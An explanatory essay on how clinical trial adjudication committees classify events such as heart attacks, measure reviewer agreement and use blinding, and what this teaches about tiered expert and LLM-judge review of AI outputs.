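# Tiered expert adjudication: what clinical trial committees can teach the oversight of AI outputs

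## How clinical trials use committees to judge medical events

A clinical trial compares treatments by giving them to groups of patients, usually assigned at random, and counting certain outcomes, called endpoints, in each group. In trials of heart drugs, the main endpoint is often a composite called MACE (major adverse cardiovascular events), which includes death from a cardiovascular cause, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal stroke. If 300 patients on the old drug have such an event and only 240 in an equally large group on the new drug do, the new drug looks better. But someone had to decide that each of those 540 patients really had one of these events and not something similar.

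Many large trials use an adjudication committee (also called a clinical events committee or endpoint committee) to classify suspected medical events. The committee's independent specialists read the records of each event and use written criteria to decide which category it belongs to. The site investigator, the doctor at the participating hospital who first reports the event, usually has a diagnosis already, but the analysis uses the committee's decision instead. According to *Endpoint adjudication in cardiovascular clinical trials* (Khan, Usman and colleagues, 2023), trials use committees in the hope that fewer misclassified events will mean less statistical noise and bias, but people have questioned whether this always holds, given the time and money that committees take.

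### Why "heart attack" can need judgement

Some endpoints need almost no judgement. The Danish trial in *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*, which tests a faster way to rule out heart attacks, identifies deaths from the social security register. Khan and colleagues think trials may not need a committee when the main endpoint is death or hospital admission from any cause. They see a stronger case for one when the endpoint is a heart attack, bleeding or unstable angina (chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart, without the muscle death of a heart attack).

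A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, is the death of heart muscle cells because too little blood reached them. Doctors can see the dead cells only under a microscope at autopsy, so they diagnose living patients from indirect evidence. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, August 2026) gives the current international definition, which has two parts. First, the patient must have acute injury to the heart muscle. This means that the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, rises or falls, with at least one reading above the level that 99% of healthy people of the same sex stay below. Second, at least one further sign must indicate that poor blood supply caused the injury: symptoms, changes on the electrocardiogram (ECG), or a scan showing either an acute problem in a coronary artery or a part of the heart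 wall that has newly died or stopped moving properly.

A troponin test alone can't settle whether a patient has had a heart attack. The review *Non-ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction* recounts that as the tests grew more sensitive, hospital doctors kept asking cardiologists about patients who had high troponin but no sign of reduced blood flow to the heart. Mills and colleagues call the diagnosis especially hard in people who are acutely ill or have just had a heart procedure, because heart muscle injury is common in both groups and has many causes. Even among patients with acute injury who lack the classic ST-segment elevation on an ECG, later imaging points to a different diagnosis in about 1 in 20.

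The definition of a heart attack also changes. International task forces issued versions in 2000, 2007, 2012 and 2018 before the present one, which replaces the numbered types with three categories: primary, secondary to another illness, and procedure-related. Nicholas Mills, who co-chaired the task force, said in a statement from the European Society of Cardiology (2026) that the numbered system was "not always easy to apply in clinical practice".

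Strokes can be similarly hard to classify. A patient whose speech slurs for half an hour and then returns to normal may have had a small stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow that leaves no lasting damage. A trial may count only the stroke. If it was a stroke, investigators may also need to know whether a clot or a bleed caused it.

The differences add up when hundreds of hospitals make these decisions. In *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials*, Seltzer, Turner and colleagues (2015) reported on a meeting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) co-sponsored. They note that doctors with similar training at the same institution can legitimately disagree about an event, and they expect more disagreement across countries and medical cultures. They were most worried about trials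 of drugs for conditions such as arthritis or diabetes, where the site investigators are not cardiologists. In one such trial, the sites and the committee disagreed in almost half of cases on whether a death was cardiovascular. That figure deserves some caution because it is unpublished and comes from the files of a company that specialises in running these committees and employs the lead author. Seltzer and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal.

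### One suspected heart attack, from report to verdict

Suppose a 67-year-old woman in a trial of a diabetes drug arrives at her local hospital short of breath. She has a chest infection, no chest pain and a troponin level somewhat above the normal limit. The doctor treating her writes "possible heart attack" in the notes.

The site investigator reports the event to the trial. Well-run trials also look for events in other ways, since a busy hospital can overlook one or file it under another name. Staff in the heart-surgery trial described in *Multicentre, adaptive, double-blind, three-arm, placebo-controlled, non-inferiority trial examining antimicrobial prophylaxis duration* review every participant's records and telephone each of them 30, 90 and 180 days after the operation. In the diabetes trials behind *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes*, researchers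 also searched the trial databases for medical terms that might point to an unreported event. Seltzer and colleagues recommend searching this broadly, but acknowledge that it turns up many weak cases, such as palpitations or swollen ankles with nothing else wrong. A well-chosen question on the report form can remove some of these early. For example, the investigator can indicate that a patient's shortness of breath was an asthma attack.

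*When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (Held, 2018) describes how large centres, such as the one in Uppsala, Sweden, then prepare a dossier for the reviewers. An endpoint office gathers the hospital notes, ECGs, laboratory results and scan reports into a single file, asks the hospital about anything missing, checks that the file is complete and sends it to the reviewers. Somebody also has to redact the file so that the reviewers don't learn which treatment the patient received, because knowing it could bias their verdict. Withholding this information is called blinding. Redaction doesn't always work. In the Danish trial, the committee is formally blind, but in most cases a reader could work out the patient's group from the medical record.

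Two specialists then read the file separately. Held calls this the most common arrangement at the large centres, but notes that nobody has good scientific evidence for how the review should be run. Seltzer and colleagues prefer separate votes to a group discussion because one dominating personality can sway the group. If the two reviewers agree on every point, the case is closed. Suppose they disagree here. One decides that the infection strained the woman's heart enough to cause a heart attack. The other sees injury to the heart muscle but no convincing evidence that poor blood supply caused it.

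Trials settle such a split in different ways. Some ask the two reviewers to discuss it, and some convene senior specialists. In the kidney-disease trial described in *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, two reviewers discuss each case and take it to the committee's chair if they cannot agree. Other committees decide by majority vote, which usually works but can fail. With three voters, one may say yes, one no, and the third that the file has too little information to tell. Whichever method it uses, the committee records its verdict, and the statisticians count the woman as having had a heart attack or not.

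Ideally, the committee gathers records and judges events while the trial is still running, because a missing ECG is easy to request the week after an admission but may be gone years later. *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial* reports that when an independent committee of five experts re-examined blocked-artery events in a trial of the leukaemia drug ponatinib, it had only the trial's own database and no original hospital documents.

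### The charter

The committee's rules go into a charter, which the organisers should write before the first case arrives. It defines each endpoint exactly, so that reviewers apply the same test to the first patient and the last, even if cardiologists revise the textbook definition in between. Seltzer and colleagues also want it to say whether the committee will see only the events that sites report or also search for ones they missed, what goes into the dossier, and which gaps make a case impossible to assess. It should also say whether members vote only on whether a stroke occurred or on its type as well, and whether they must be unanimous. Bram Zuckerman of the FDA added the members' qualifications and the procedures for quality assurance, at a workshop summarised in *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021) from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI), which runs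 such committees.

Even a small rule can change how many events are counted. The experts in the ponatinib review treated two events in one patient within 48 hours as potentially a single event, and events further apart as separate. Counting two close events as one or as two is defensible, but someone who chose after seeing the results could bias the comparison. Writing the rule down first guards against this.

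Under a strict charter, a committee may reject a reported heart attack because the file lacks evidence that the definition requires. The rejection doesn't mean that the site doctor was wrong to treat the patient for one.

### The safety board and the regulators

The adjudication committee is separate from the data monitoring committee, or safety board, another group of outside experts with which it is often confused. The monitoring committee reviews the accumulating results of the whole trial while it runs, often with the treatment groups revealed, and advises the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) to continue, change or stop it. The idea goes back at least to 1967, when advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) recounts that they did so because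 people close to a trial may not read its interim results objectively.

The adjudication committee looks at one patient at a time and should know nothing about how the groups compare. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) advises that members of the safety board should not adjudicate endpoints, because they have access to unblinded data. The board still needs the committee's verdicts in time to weigh benefit and harm properly. In the anaesthesia trial described in *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications*, the safety board has met three times and recommended continuing, while a separate blinded committee decides which patients had lung complications after surgery.

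Regulators recommend adjudication committees more than they require them. The main international standard for running trials comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the European text as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Under its section on these committees, which took effect in the EU in July 2025, sponsors may set one up "where appropriate" to check whether reported endpoints meet the trial's criteria. Expectations are firmer once a committee exists, and its members should typically be blind to treatment, even in an open-label trial, where patients and doctors know who gets what. Members also need relevant expertise and managed conflicts of interest, and the committee needs written procedures, such as a charter, and a record of its decisions.

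The FDA's 2024 document contains the same advice on blinding, but the agency lists it as a draft that is not in effect, so the 2006 guidance applies until the draft is finalised. Neither document requires sponsors to use an adjudication committee. Participants at the meeting that Seltzer and colleagues reported advised against using one for the standard MACE endpoints in blinded trials run by cardiologists, and the FDA's heart specialists there agreed.

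### Two ways to be wrong

In a hypothetical trial, the site investigator and the committee each classify the same 1,000 suspected heart attacks.

| | Committee: heart attack | Committee: not a heart attack | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site: heart attack | 170 | 40 | 210 |
| Site: not a heart attack | 30 | 760 | 790 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

We assume for now that the committee's answer is correct. The false-negative rate, the share of true events that the site called non-events, is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The false-positive rate, the share of true non-events that the site called events, is 40 out of 800, or 5%.

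The committee overturned 40 of the 210 cases that the site called heart attacks. That 19% is the share of the site's positive calls that were wrong, not its false-positive rate, and it depends heavily on how common real events are. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases were real heart attacks and the site were exactly as accurate as before, it would catch 17, miss 3, and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. About three in four of its positive calls (49 of 66) would then be wrong, although neither error rate would have changed.

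In this table, "correct" means matching the committee's verdict, and a committee can be wrong. The cardiologist Chris O'Connor argued at the DCRI workshop that committees lack important bedside information that never makes it into the documents. If the site investigator saw something real that the file left out, a good diagnosis will appear in the table as a false positive.

### The same problem with AI outputs

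Overseers of a widely used AI system face a similar sorting problem on a much larger scale. Some outputs will be harmful or against the rules, such as dangerous medical advice, help with a weapon, or an action the user never authorised. Telling these apart from harmless outputs can take a doctor, a chemist or a security engineer, and there are far too few of them. If a service produces a million outputs a day and an expert needs five minutes for each, reading everything would take more than 83,000 hours of work a day, or over 10,000 experts on eight-hour shifts.

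Overseers therefore put a cheaper first tier in front of the experts, who form the expert tier. The first tier looks at every output and decides which ones to pass on, or escalate, to the experts. It may consist of trained non-specialists, simple software, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model that grades the outputs of AI systems. If the first tier escalates one output in a thousand, the million outputs become 1,000 cases and about 83 hours of reading, which eleven experts can manage. Participants at the 2021 workshop suggested a similar division of labour for clinical trials, in which algorithms might identify the relatively clear events and leave the unclear ones to human adjudicators. In AI oversight, the first tier can make the same two kinds of error as a site investigator. It can escalate a harmless output (a false positive), which takes five minutes of an expert's time,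 or miss a harmful one (a false negative), which no expert then sees unless someone goes looking for it.

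## How far experts agree with one another

In the hypothetical trial, the committee's verdicts stood in for the truth. How safe that is depends partly on whether other specialists would have reached the same verdicts from the same files. If specialists often disagree, some of the site's "errors" only reflect which specialist happened to read the case.

Specialists can agree with each other much more or less often than the sites agree with the committee. Neither rate shows whether the verdicts are true. Two cardiologists can agree that a man had no heart attack and both be wrong because the hospital never sent the blood test that would have shown one.

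### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same answer, but reviewers agree on many cases by chance. Two reviewers who each answer at random, "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, will agree on about 82% of cases.

Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two reviewers achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

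kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

In the hypothetical trial, the site and the committee both called 170 cases heart attacks and both called 760 something else, so they agreed on 93%. The site called 21% of all cases heart attacks and the committee called 20%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 4.2% of cases (21% × 20%) and no in 63.2% (79% × 80%), so they would agree on 67.4% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.930 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.79.

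Now take the version with only 20 real heart attacks and the same error rates.

| | 200 real events | 20 real events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both: heart attack | 170 | 17 |
| Site only: heart attack | 40 | 49 |
| Committee only: heart attack | 30 | 3 |
| Both: not a heart attack | 760 | 931 |
| Observed agreement | 93.0% | 94.8% |
| Chance agreement | 67.4% | 91.7% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.38 |

Observed agreement has risen slightly but kappa has halved, even though the site doctors are exactly as accurate as before. Because nearly every answer is no, chance alone would produce 91.7% agreement. That leaves only about eight percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and the 52 disagreements take up more than half of them.

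The ENOS trial tested a skin patch containing glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, in 4,011 patients with acute stroke. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* (Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) compared the site investigators' diagnoses of serious harms with those of blinded central adjudicators. They agreed on 76% of disorders of the brain and nerves, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72. For breathing disorders they agreed on 73%, but kappa was only 0.35. The adjudicators classed 262 of the 294 breathing disorders as pneumonia, so someone who wrote "pneumonia" every time would have agreed with them on 89%, more often than the investigators did.

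In AI oversight, harmful outputs may be very rare. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything agrees with the experts 99.9% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Kappa reveals that failure, but it can also give a careful reviewer a mediocre score. It is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, and comparing kappas from studies with very different shares of real events can mislead.

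### Two cardiologists and an arbiter

In *Good interobserver agreement was attainable on outcome adjudication*, a Danish group (Kjoller, Hilden and colleagues, 2012) measured how well three cardiologists on the same committee agreed. The cardiologists classified every possible event in a trial of patients with stable coronary heart disease. There were 5,475 nonfatal events and 362 deaths. Two of the three, picked at random and blind to treatment, read each file. If they disagreed, the third had to choose the more likely of their two answers. Kappa between pairs of cardiologists ranged from 0.75 to 0.80 for nonfatal events and from 0.65 to 0.90 for deaths.

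The arbiter overruled the three cardiologists on 4.3%, 9.5% and 6.1% of their nonfatal classifications, and on 12%, 9% and 10% of their classifications of deaths. Each disagreement between a pair of readers leaves one of them overruled, so the pairs must have disagreed at about twice these rates. If the three shared the reading evenly, the pairs disagreed on roughly 13% of nonfatal files and 20% of deaths.

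Merging stable angina, unstable angina and heart attack into a single category barely improved agreement, which suggests that confusion between neighbouring diagnoses, such as unstable angina and a small heart attack, was not the main source of disagreement.

Kjoller and colleagues call the agreement "reasonably high", which seems fair, but it comes from only three people in one trial. The arbiter was whichever cardiologist had not yet read the file, and was no more likely to be right than the other two.

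### Site doctors against the committee

Trials more often report a confirmation rate, the share of site-reported events that the committee accepted. *Characterization of cardiovascular clinical events and impact of event adjudication* (2019) gives these rates for STABILITY, a trial of the drug darapladib in 15,828 patients with stable coronary heart disease. The committee reviewed 7,096 events and confirmed 71.8%. Agreement was above 80% for nonfatal heart attacks and causes of death. But the committee confirmed only half of the 967 hospital admissions for heart failure and a quarter of the 1,407 for unstable angina. Those two diagnoses account for about three quarters of all rejections.

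That doesn't mean the site doctors were bad at recognising angina. The trial required them to report every potential event, including doubtful ones, and unstable angina causes no clear rise in troponin that could settle the diagnosis. A confirmation rate also covers only the events that sites reported, so nobody can use it to work out how many real events the sites missed or to calculate a kappa for their yes-or-no decisions.

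Heart failure causes similar disagreement in other trials. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) pooled seven trials with 46,691 patients. Novartis, a drug company that employs several of the authors, sponsored all seven. The committees confirmed between 87.9% and 99.2% of the deaths that sites attributed to cardiovascular causes, but only between 61.6% and 88.0% of heart failure admissions. Other illnesses can produce the same symptoms, and a patient may be admitted for several reasons at once.

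In stroke trials, agreement between sites and committees depends on the question. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, report kappas of 0.79 and 0.83 for the cause of death in two trials, and 0.74 for whether a bleed was major. Agreement also depends on the quality of the record. In a trial where sites and adjudicators both graded patients' disability after a stroke, their grades matched 63% of the time when the adjudicators worked from phone recordings and 87% when they had video.

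Agreement was lowest in ENOS when the reviewers judged whether the treatment had caused the harm. They chose from five answers, running from "definitely not" to "definitely". The site and the adjudicator gave the same answer for 808 of 1,452 events. Godolphin and colleagues reported a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.31.

Of the 644 disagreements, 479 were between "definitely not" and "unlikely", a distinction that would rarely change a decision about safety. If "probably" and "definitely" count as yes and everything else as no, agreement rises to 98.6%, with a kappa of 0.54. But nearly all of that agreement is about events that neither side attributed to the treatment. Of the 32 events that at least one side attributed to it, both sides agreed on only 12.

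### How a strict standard discards true events

Checking whether a committee is correct takes evidence that the committee didn't use. Wandel and colleagues looked at what happened to the patients afterwards. In general, patients with a rejected heart failure admission did not live longer than those with a confirmed one, although they should have if the committees had mostly been throwing out false alarms. In the PARADIGM-HF trial, 36.7% of patients died after a confirmed admission and 36.4% after a rejected one, against 14.2% of patients with no reported heart failure admission. The main exception was the smallest trial, where patients with rejected admissions did better, but only 18 of them died.

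This suggests that the committees were removing more than noise, but it doesn't prove that the rejected admissions were heart failure. As Wandel and colleagues point out, going into hospital for any reason is a bad sign in these patients.

PARAGON-HF, which compared the combination drug sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4,822 patients with heart failure, gives a more direct test. According to FDA's briefing document on the drug, the committee's charter aimed for high specificity (few false positives) and accepted low sensitivity (more false negatives). The committee rejected about three in ten of the heart failure admissions that sites reported, and Wandel and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes nearly 92% of those rejections to inadequate documentation.

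At the agency's request, three heart failure specialists, blind to treatment, reread the rejected admissions. Each gave a probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% that the event was real, and the analysts averaged the three. Across the 562 events in the FDA's analysis, the averages added up to about 228 real admissions. If these specialists judged well, the strict standard had removed about 228 real events along with about 334 false ones.

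The lost events mattered because the trial had narrowly missed statistical significance. The main result had a p-value of 0.059 (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drugs worked equally well), and it had to be below 0.048. Adding the restored events lowered it to 0.045, and using all the events as the sites had reported them lowered it to 0.014. The estimated benefit changed little, from 13% fewer deaths and admissions in the first two analyses to 16% fewer in the third. The FDA attributed the lower p-values to the larger number of events. It gave the extra analyses less weight than the planned one because they came after the result was known.

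Experts who judge AI outputs could make the same mistake. If a rule lets them confirm harm only when the transcript proves it, they will count some harmful outputs as harmless because part of the conversation is missing.

### Clinicians rating chatbots

The largest body of data on experts judging AI answers comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health questions. Doctors read a conversation and a model's response, then decide whether the response meets a criterion, such as asking the user for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 doctors on 29,511 cases. Most cases had two graders, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

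Chance could account for much of that agreement, because the doctors marked 77% of judgements as "met", and at that rate two of them would agree about 65% of the time even if they marked at random. A rough calculation gives a kappa a little under 0.4, about half of what the Danish cardiologists achieved. HealthBench, as Borgohain and Mariathas cite it, puts agreement between doctors at 55% to 75%, which is lower than the 77.5% of cases without a split, so it presumably counts agreement differently.

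Differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, so a few harsh or lenient graders were not the main problem. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's question more than doubled the odds of the doctors disagreeing, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Similarly, the stroke adjudicators agreed more often when they had video. But missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would leave most disagreements in place.

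Psychiatrists agreed with one another less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, using five-point scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide, self-harm and psychosis.

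The intraclass correlation should be read with caution here. Like kappa, it falls when the cases are very similar, because small differences of opinion then outweigh the real differences between answers. A typical score lay only about half a point from the average of the three psychiatrists. This distance differed little between topics, at 0.60 of a point for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

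The psychiatrists clearly disagreed on one quality, though, which was whether the chatbot was open about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for this, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy.

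Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could settle such disputes, because one of the psychiatrists would have to give up a reasonable clinical philosophy. That seems too pessimistic for this dispute. A trial charter settles this kind of question by setting a rule, and cardiologists apply definitions of a heart attack that they might have written differently. If the charter required an explicit reminder, all three psychiatrists could check for one. A charter would help less with another of the psychiatrists' complaints, which was that each had to imagine the person reading the answer and might imagine someone different. One of them also said that there is no equivalent of a blood test for a good response.

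Another study suggests that more detailed criteria can improve agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a benchmark that measures how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Six clinicians divided up 90 simulated conversations so that three rated each one, using a form with 30 defined items. The researchers checked the clinicians' agreement and gave feedback after every 30 conversations. Agreement reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters.

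The form probably helped the clinicians agree, but other things may have too. They used all the rating categories fairly often, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. All six also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and may have shared habits that outside clinicians would not have.

Even here, the three clinicians split two to one on 113 of 450 ratings. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The scoring rules may explain part of this, because a single serious fault puts the whole rating in the worst category. A clinician who notices the fault and one who doesn't can therefore give opposite ratings.

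Bentley and colleagues also measured agreement between the clinicians and an LLM judge, the kind that matters for a first tier. The judge's ratings matched the clinicians' majority verdicts with an alpha of 0.81. This is higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a majority verdict smooths out individual quirks. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. The four models they tried as judges missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' majority had put in the most harmful category.

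An automated judge can also do very well on clear cases but only moderately well on ordinary ones. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a safety judge almost perfectly separated conversations chosen as high-risk from those chosen as low-risk. But when 27 clinicians rated individual chatbot replies for concerning behaviour, their ratings correlated with the judge's at only 0.49. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study in which the weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, so a single overall figure would hide the aspects on which they barely agreed.

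Experts may also agree less on the cases a first tier sends them than on a random sample, because many of those cases will be borderline. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% for borderline abnormal cells.

### What a "final" verdict means

A committee's verdict ends the trial's review of a case, even if the verdict is uncertain. The arbiter in the Danish trial had to choose the more likely of two answers, so a case the arbiter thought 55% likely to be a heart attack would be recorded in the same way as a clear one.

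Taking the majority view of several experts can improve accuracy. If each of three experts is right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The gain shrinks if their errors are correlated, for example because all three read the same incomplete file. When the experts disagree about what a good answer is, a vote only shows which view had more supporters on the panel.

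The rereading of PARAGON-HF preserved more of the experts' judgment than yes-or-no verdicts would have. Of the 562 events, 450 had an average probability above 0% but below 100%. The statisticians then made 1,000 versions of the trial's data and included each event in proportion to its probability, so that one rated at 75% appeared in about 750 of them. Norman Stockbridge of the FDA, quoted by the medical news site MDedge, called sorting events into yes and no "wasteful of information".

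Replacing the probabilities with a 50% cutoff would have lost information but changed the total count only slightly. Restoring every event with an average above 50% would have brought back 203 events, or 248 with the 45 exact ties included, compared with 228 using the probabilities. The lost information matters more when someone has to decide about a single case, as overseers of AI systems often do.

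Averaging also loses information about how much experts disagree. Three experts who all answer 50% are unsure, while three who answer 0%, 50% and 100% are divided, but both panels average 50%. More evidence might help the unsure panel, but the divided one may need a clearer criterion. When one psychiatrist rates an answer 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, which neither of them chose. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the individual ratings, with a note of the clinical approach behind each.

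An overseer still has to release or block the output. Under a majority rule, a reply that two clinicians call best practice and one calls highly harmful is released, as is a reply that all three approve. Where suicide is the risk, an overseer might prefer to block any reply that even one clinician rates as highly harmful. If the individual ratings have been kept, the overseer can count how many more replies this rule would block before adopting it, without asking the clinicians to reread them.

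## Blinding and the bias it prevents

Expert verdicts contain some errors under any voting rule. If reviewers in a trial make errors at the same rate in both groups of patients, the trial will usually understate the difference between the treatments. If the rate is higher in one group, which statisticians call differential error, the trial can show a difference that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Blinding mainly protects against differential error.

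### How equal error shrinks a difference

Suppose 30% of patients on an old drug and 10% of patients on a new one really have a heart attack, a difference of 20 percentage points. The reviewers have false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% each. In the old-drug group, they correctly count 95% of the heart attacks (28.5% of the group) and wrongly count 5% of the other patients (3.5% of the group), for a total of 32%. In the new-drug group, the total is 9.5% plus 4.5%, or 14%. The reviewers therefore observe a difference of 18 percentage points.

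The general rule follows from writing out the rate that reviewers observe in either group:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranged, this is:

observed rate = false-positive rate + true rate × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

The first term is the same in both groups, so it disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other:

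observed difference = true difference × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) uses this formula to show how quickly the loss grows. With both error rates at 15%, the 20 points become 14. If the drugs work equally well, the difference stays zero, so equal error doesn't create an effect, but it does make a real effect harder to detect. By a standard approximation, the trial in this example would need about 40% more patients with both error rates at 5%, and nearly three times as many with both at 15%.

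Trials often report a ratio instead of a difference, and the two kinds of error affect a ratio differently. If the true event rates are 10% and 8%, the ratio is 0.80. Reviewers who miss 15% of real events and count no false ones will observe 8.5% and 6.8%, and the ratio is still 0.80. Reviewers who miss nothing but have a false-positive rate of 5% will observe 14.5% and 12.6%, a ratio of 0.87. This helps explain why a strict committee can be a reasonable choice. In PARAGON-HF, the estimated benefit hardly changed when the FDA's specialists restored some of the rejected admissions, although the p-value changed.

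### How differential error creates one

Now suppose the two drugs work equally well, 10% of patients in each group have a heart attack, and the reviewers know who received which drug. Because they hope the new drug works, they unintentionally dismiss 25% of the real heart attacks in the new-drug group but only 5% in the other. They will record rates of 7.5% and 9.5%, so the new drug will seem to prevent about a fifth of heart attacks.

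With 1,000 patients in each group, chance could easily explain a gap of this size (p ≈ 0.11). With 10,000 in each, the p-value falls below one in a million, but the conclusion is still wrong. A larger trial can make up for error that affects both groups equally, but when a difference in error between the groups has produced the result, more patients only make people more confident in it.

The bias can also work against a new drug. A doctor who is nervous about the drug may report every minor symptom in the patients taking it, and so hide a real benefit.

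Blinding stops reviewers from treating the two groups differently, on purpose or by habit, so they should make errors at about the same rate in both. It doesn't make reviewers more accurate, and the error rates can still differ if a drug's side effects look like the endpoint. If a drug makes patients breathless, for example, blinded reviewers may wrongly diagnose heart failure more often in the people who take it.

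### Site doctors with and without blinding

The largest comparison of site and committee verdicts is a Cochrane review by Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016), *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*. They pooled 47 randomised trials with 275,078 patients, in which both a site assessor and a committee had judged the same subjective event. For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio between the two treatment groups (the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other) twice, once from the sites' verdicts and once from the committee's. They then divided the sites' odds ratio by the committee's. A result below 1 means the sites saw a larger benefit from the new treatment than the committee did.

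| Trials | Number | Ratio of odds ratios (95% CI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site assessors blind to treatment | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Site assessors not blind; committee's cases identified independently of them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Site assessors not blind; committee judged the cases they identified | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| All trials | 47 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |

On average, the committees made no difference to the estimated effect. The result is most convincing for the 35 trials with blinded site assessors, where the confidence interval is narrow.

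The three subgroups differed by more than chance would usually produce (P = 0.03 for the interaction). A ratio of 0.76 would be a serious bias. If the committee's odds ratio were 0.90, the sites' would be about 0.68. But this estimate comes from only two trials, and its confidence interval includes 1, as does the interval for the ten trials in the third row. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues suggest that committees may matter most when site assessors are not blind and misclassification is likely. That is sensible, but two trials are weak evidence for it.

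The ten trials are harder to interpret. Their ratio leans the other way, perhaps because doctors who knew that a patient was on the new treatment reported more doubtful events, which the committee then rejected, or perhaps by chance. Even a ratio near 1 wouldn't be very reassuring in these trials. If an unblinded doctor never reports an event, the blinded committee never sees it, so the event is missing from both sets of verdicts.

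The blinded trial POINT is an example of error that affects both groups equally. It tested clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug, added to aspirin in 4,881 patients with a recent minor stroke or transient ischaemic attack. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) compared the sites' verdicts with the committee's on the main endpoint, a composite of ischaemic stroke, heart attack and death from an ischaemic vascular cause. The sites counted 129 patients with an event in the clopidogrel group and 170 in the placebo group. The committee counted 121 and 160, about 6% fewer in each. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups, was therefore almost the same, at 0.76 from the sites and 0.75 from the committee. The sites and the committee agreed on 90.7% of these events.

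When a trial has few events, a single verdict can change the estimated effect. The sites recorded major bleeding in 23 patients on clopidogrel and 9 on placebo, while the committee recorded it in 23 and 10. The one extra placebo patient lowered the hazard ratio from 2.58 to 2.32.

Cancer trials are a better place to look for bias because they are more often open-label. In *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared local investigators with central reviewers on two outcomes judged largely from scans. For progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the local hazard ratios were on average 0.95 times the central ones across 92 reports (95% CI 0.91 to 0.98), so local investigators saw slightly more benefit. For example, a central hazard ratio of 0.70 would typically correspond to a local one of about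 0.67. For the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink, local and central results didn't differ on average across 74 reports (ratio 1.00, 95% CI 0.91 to 1.09).

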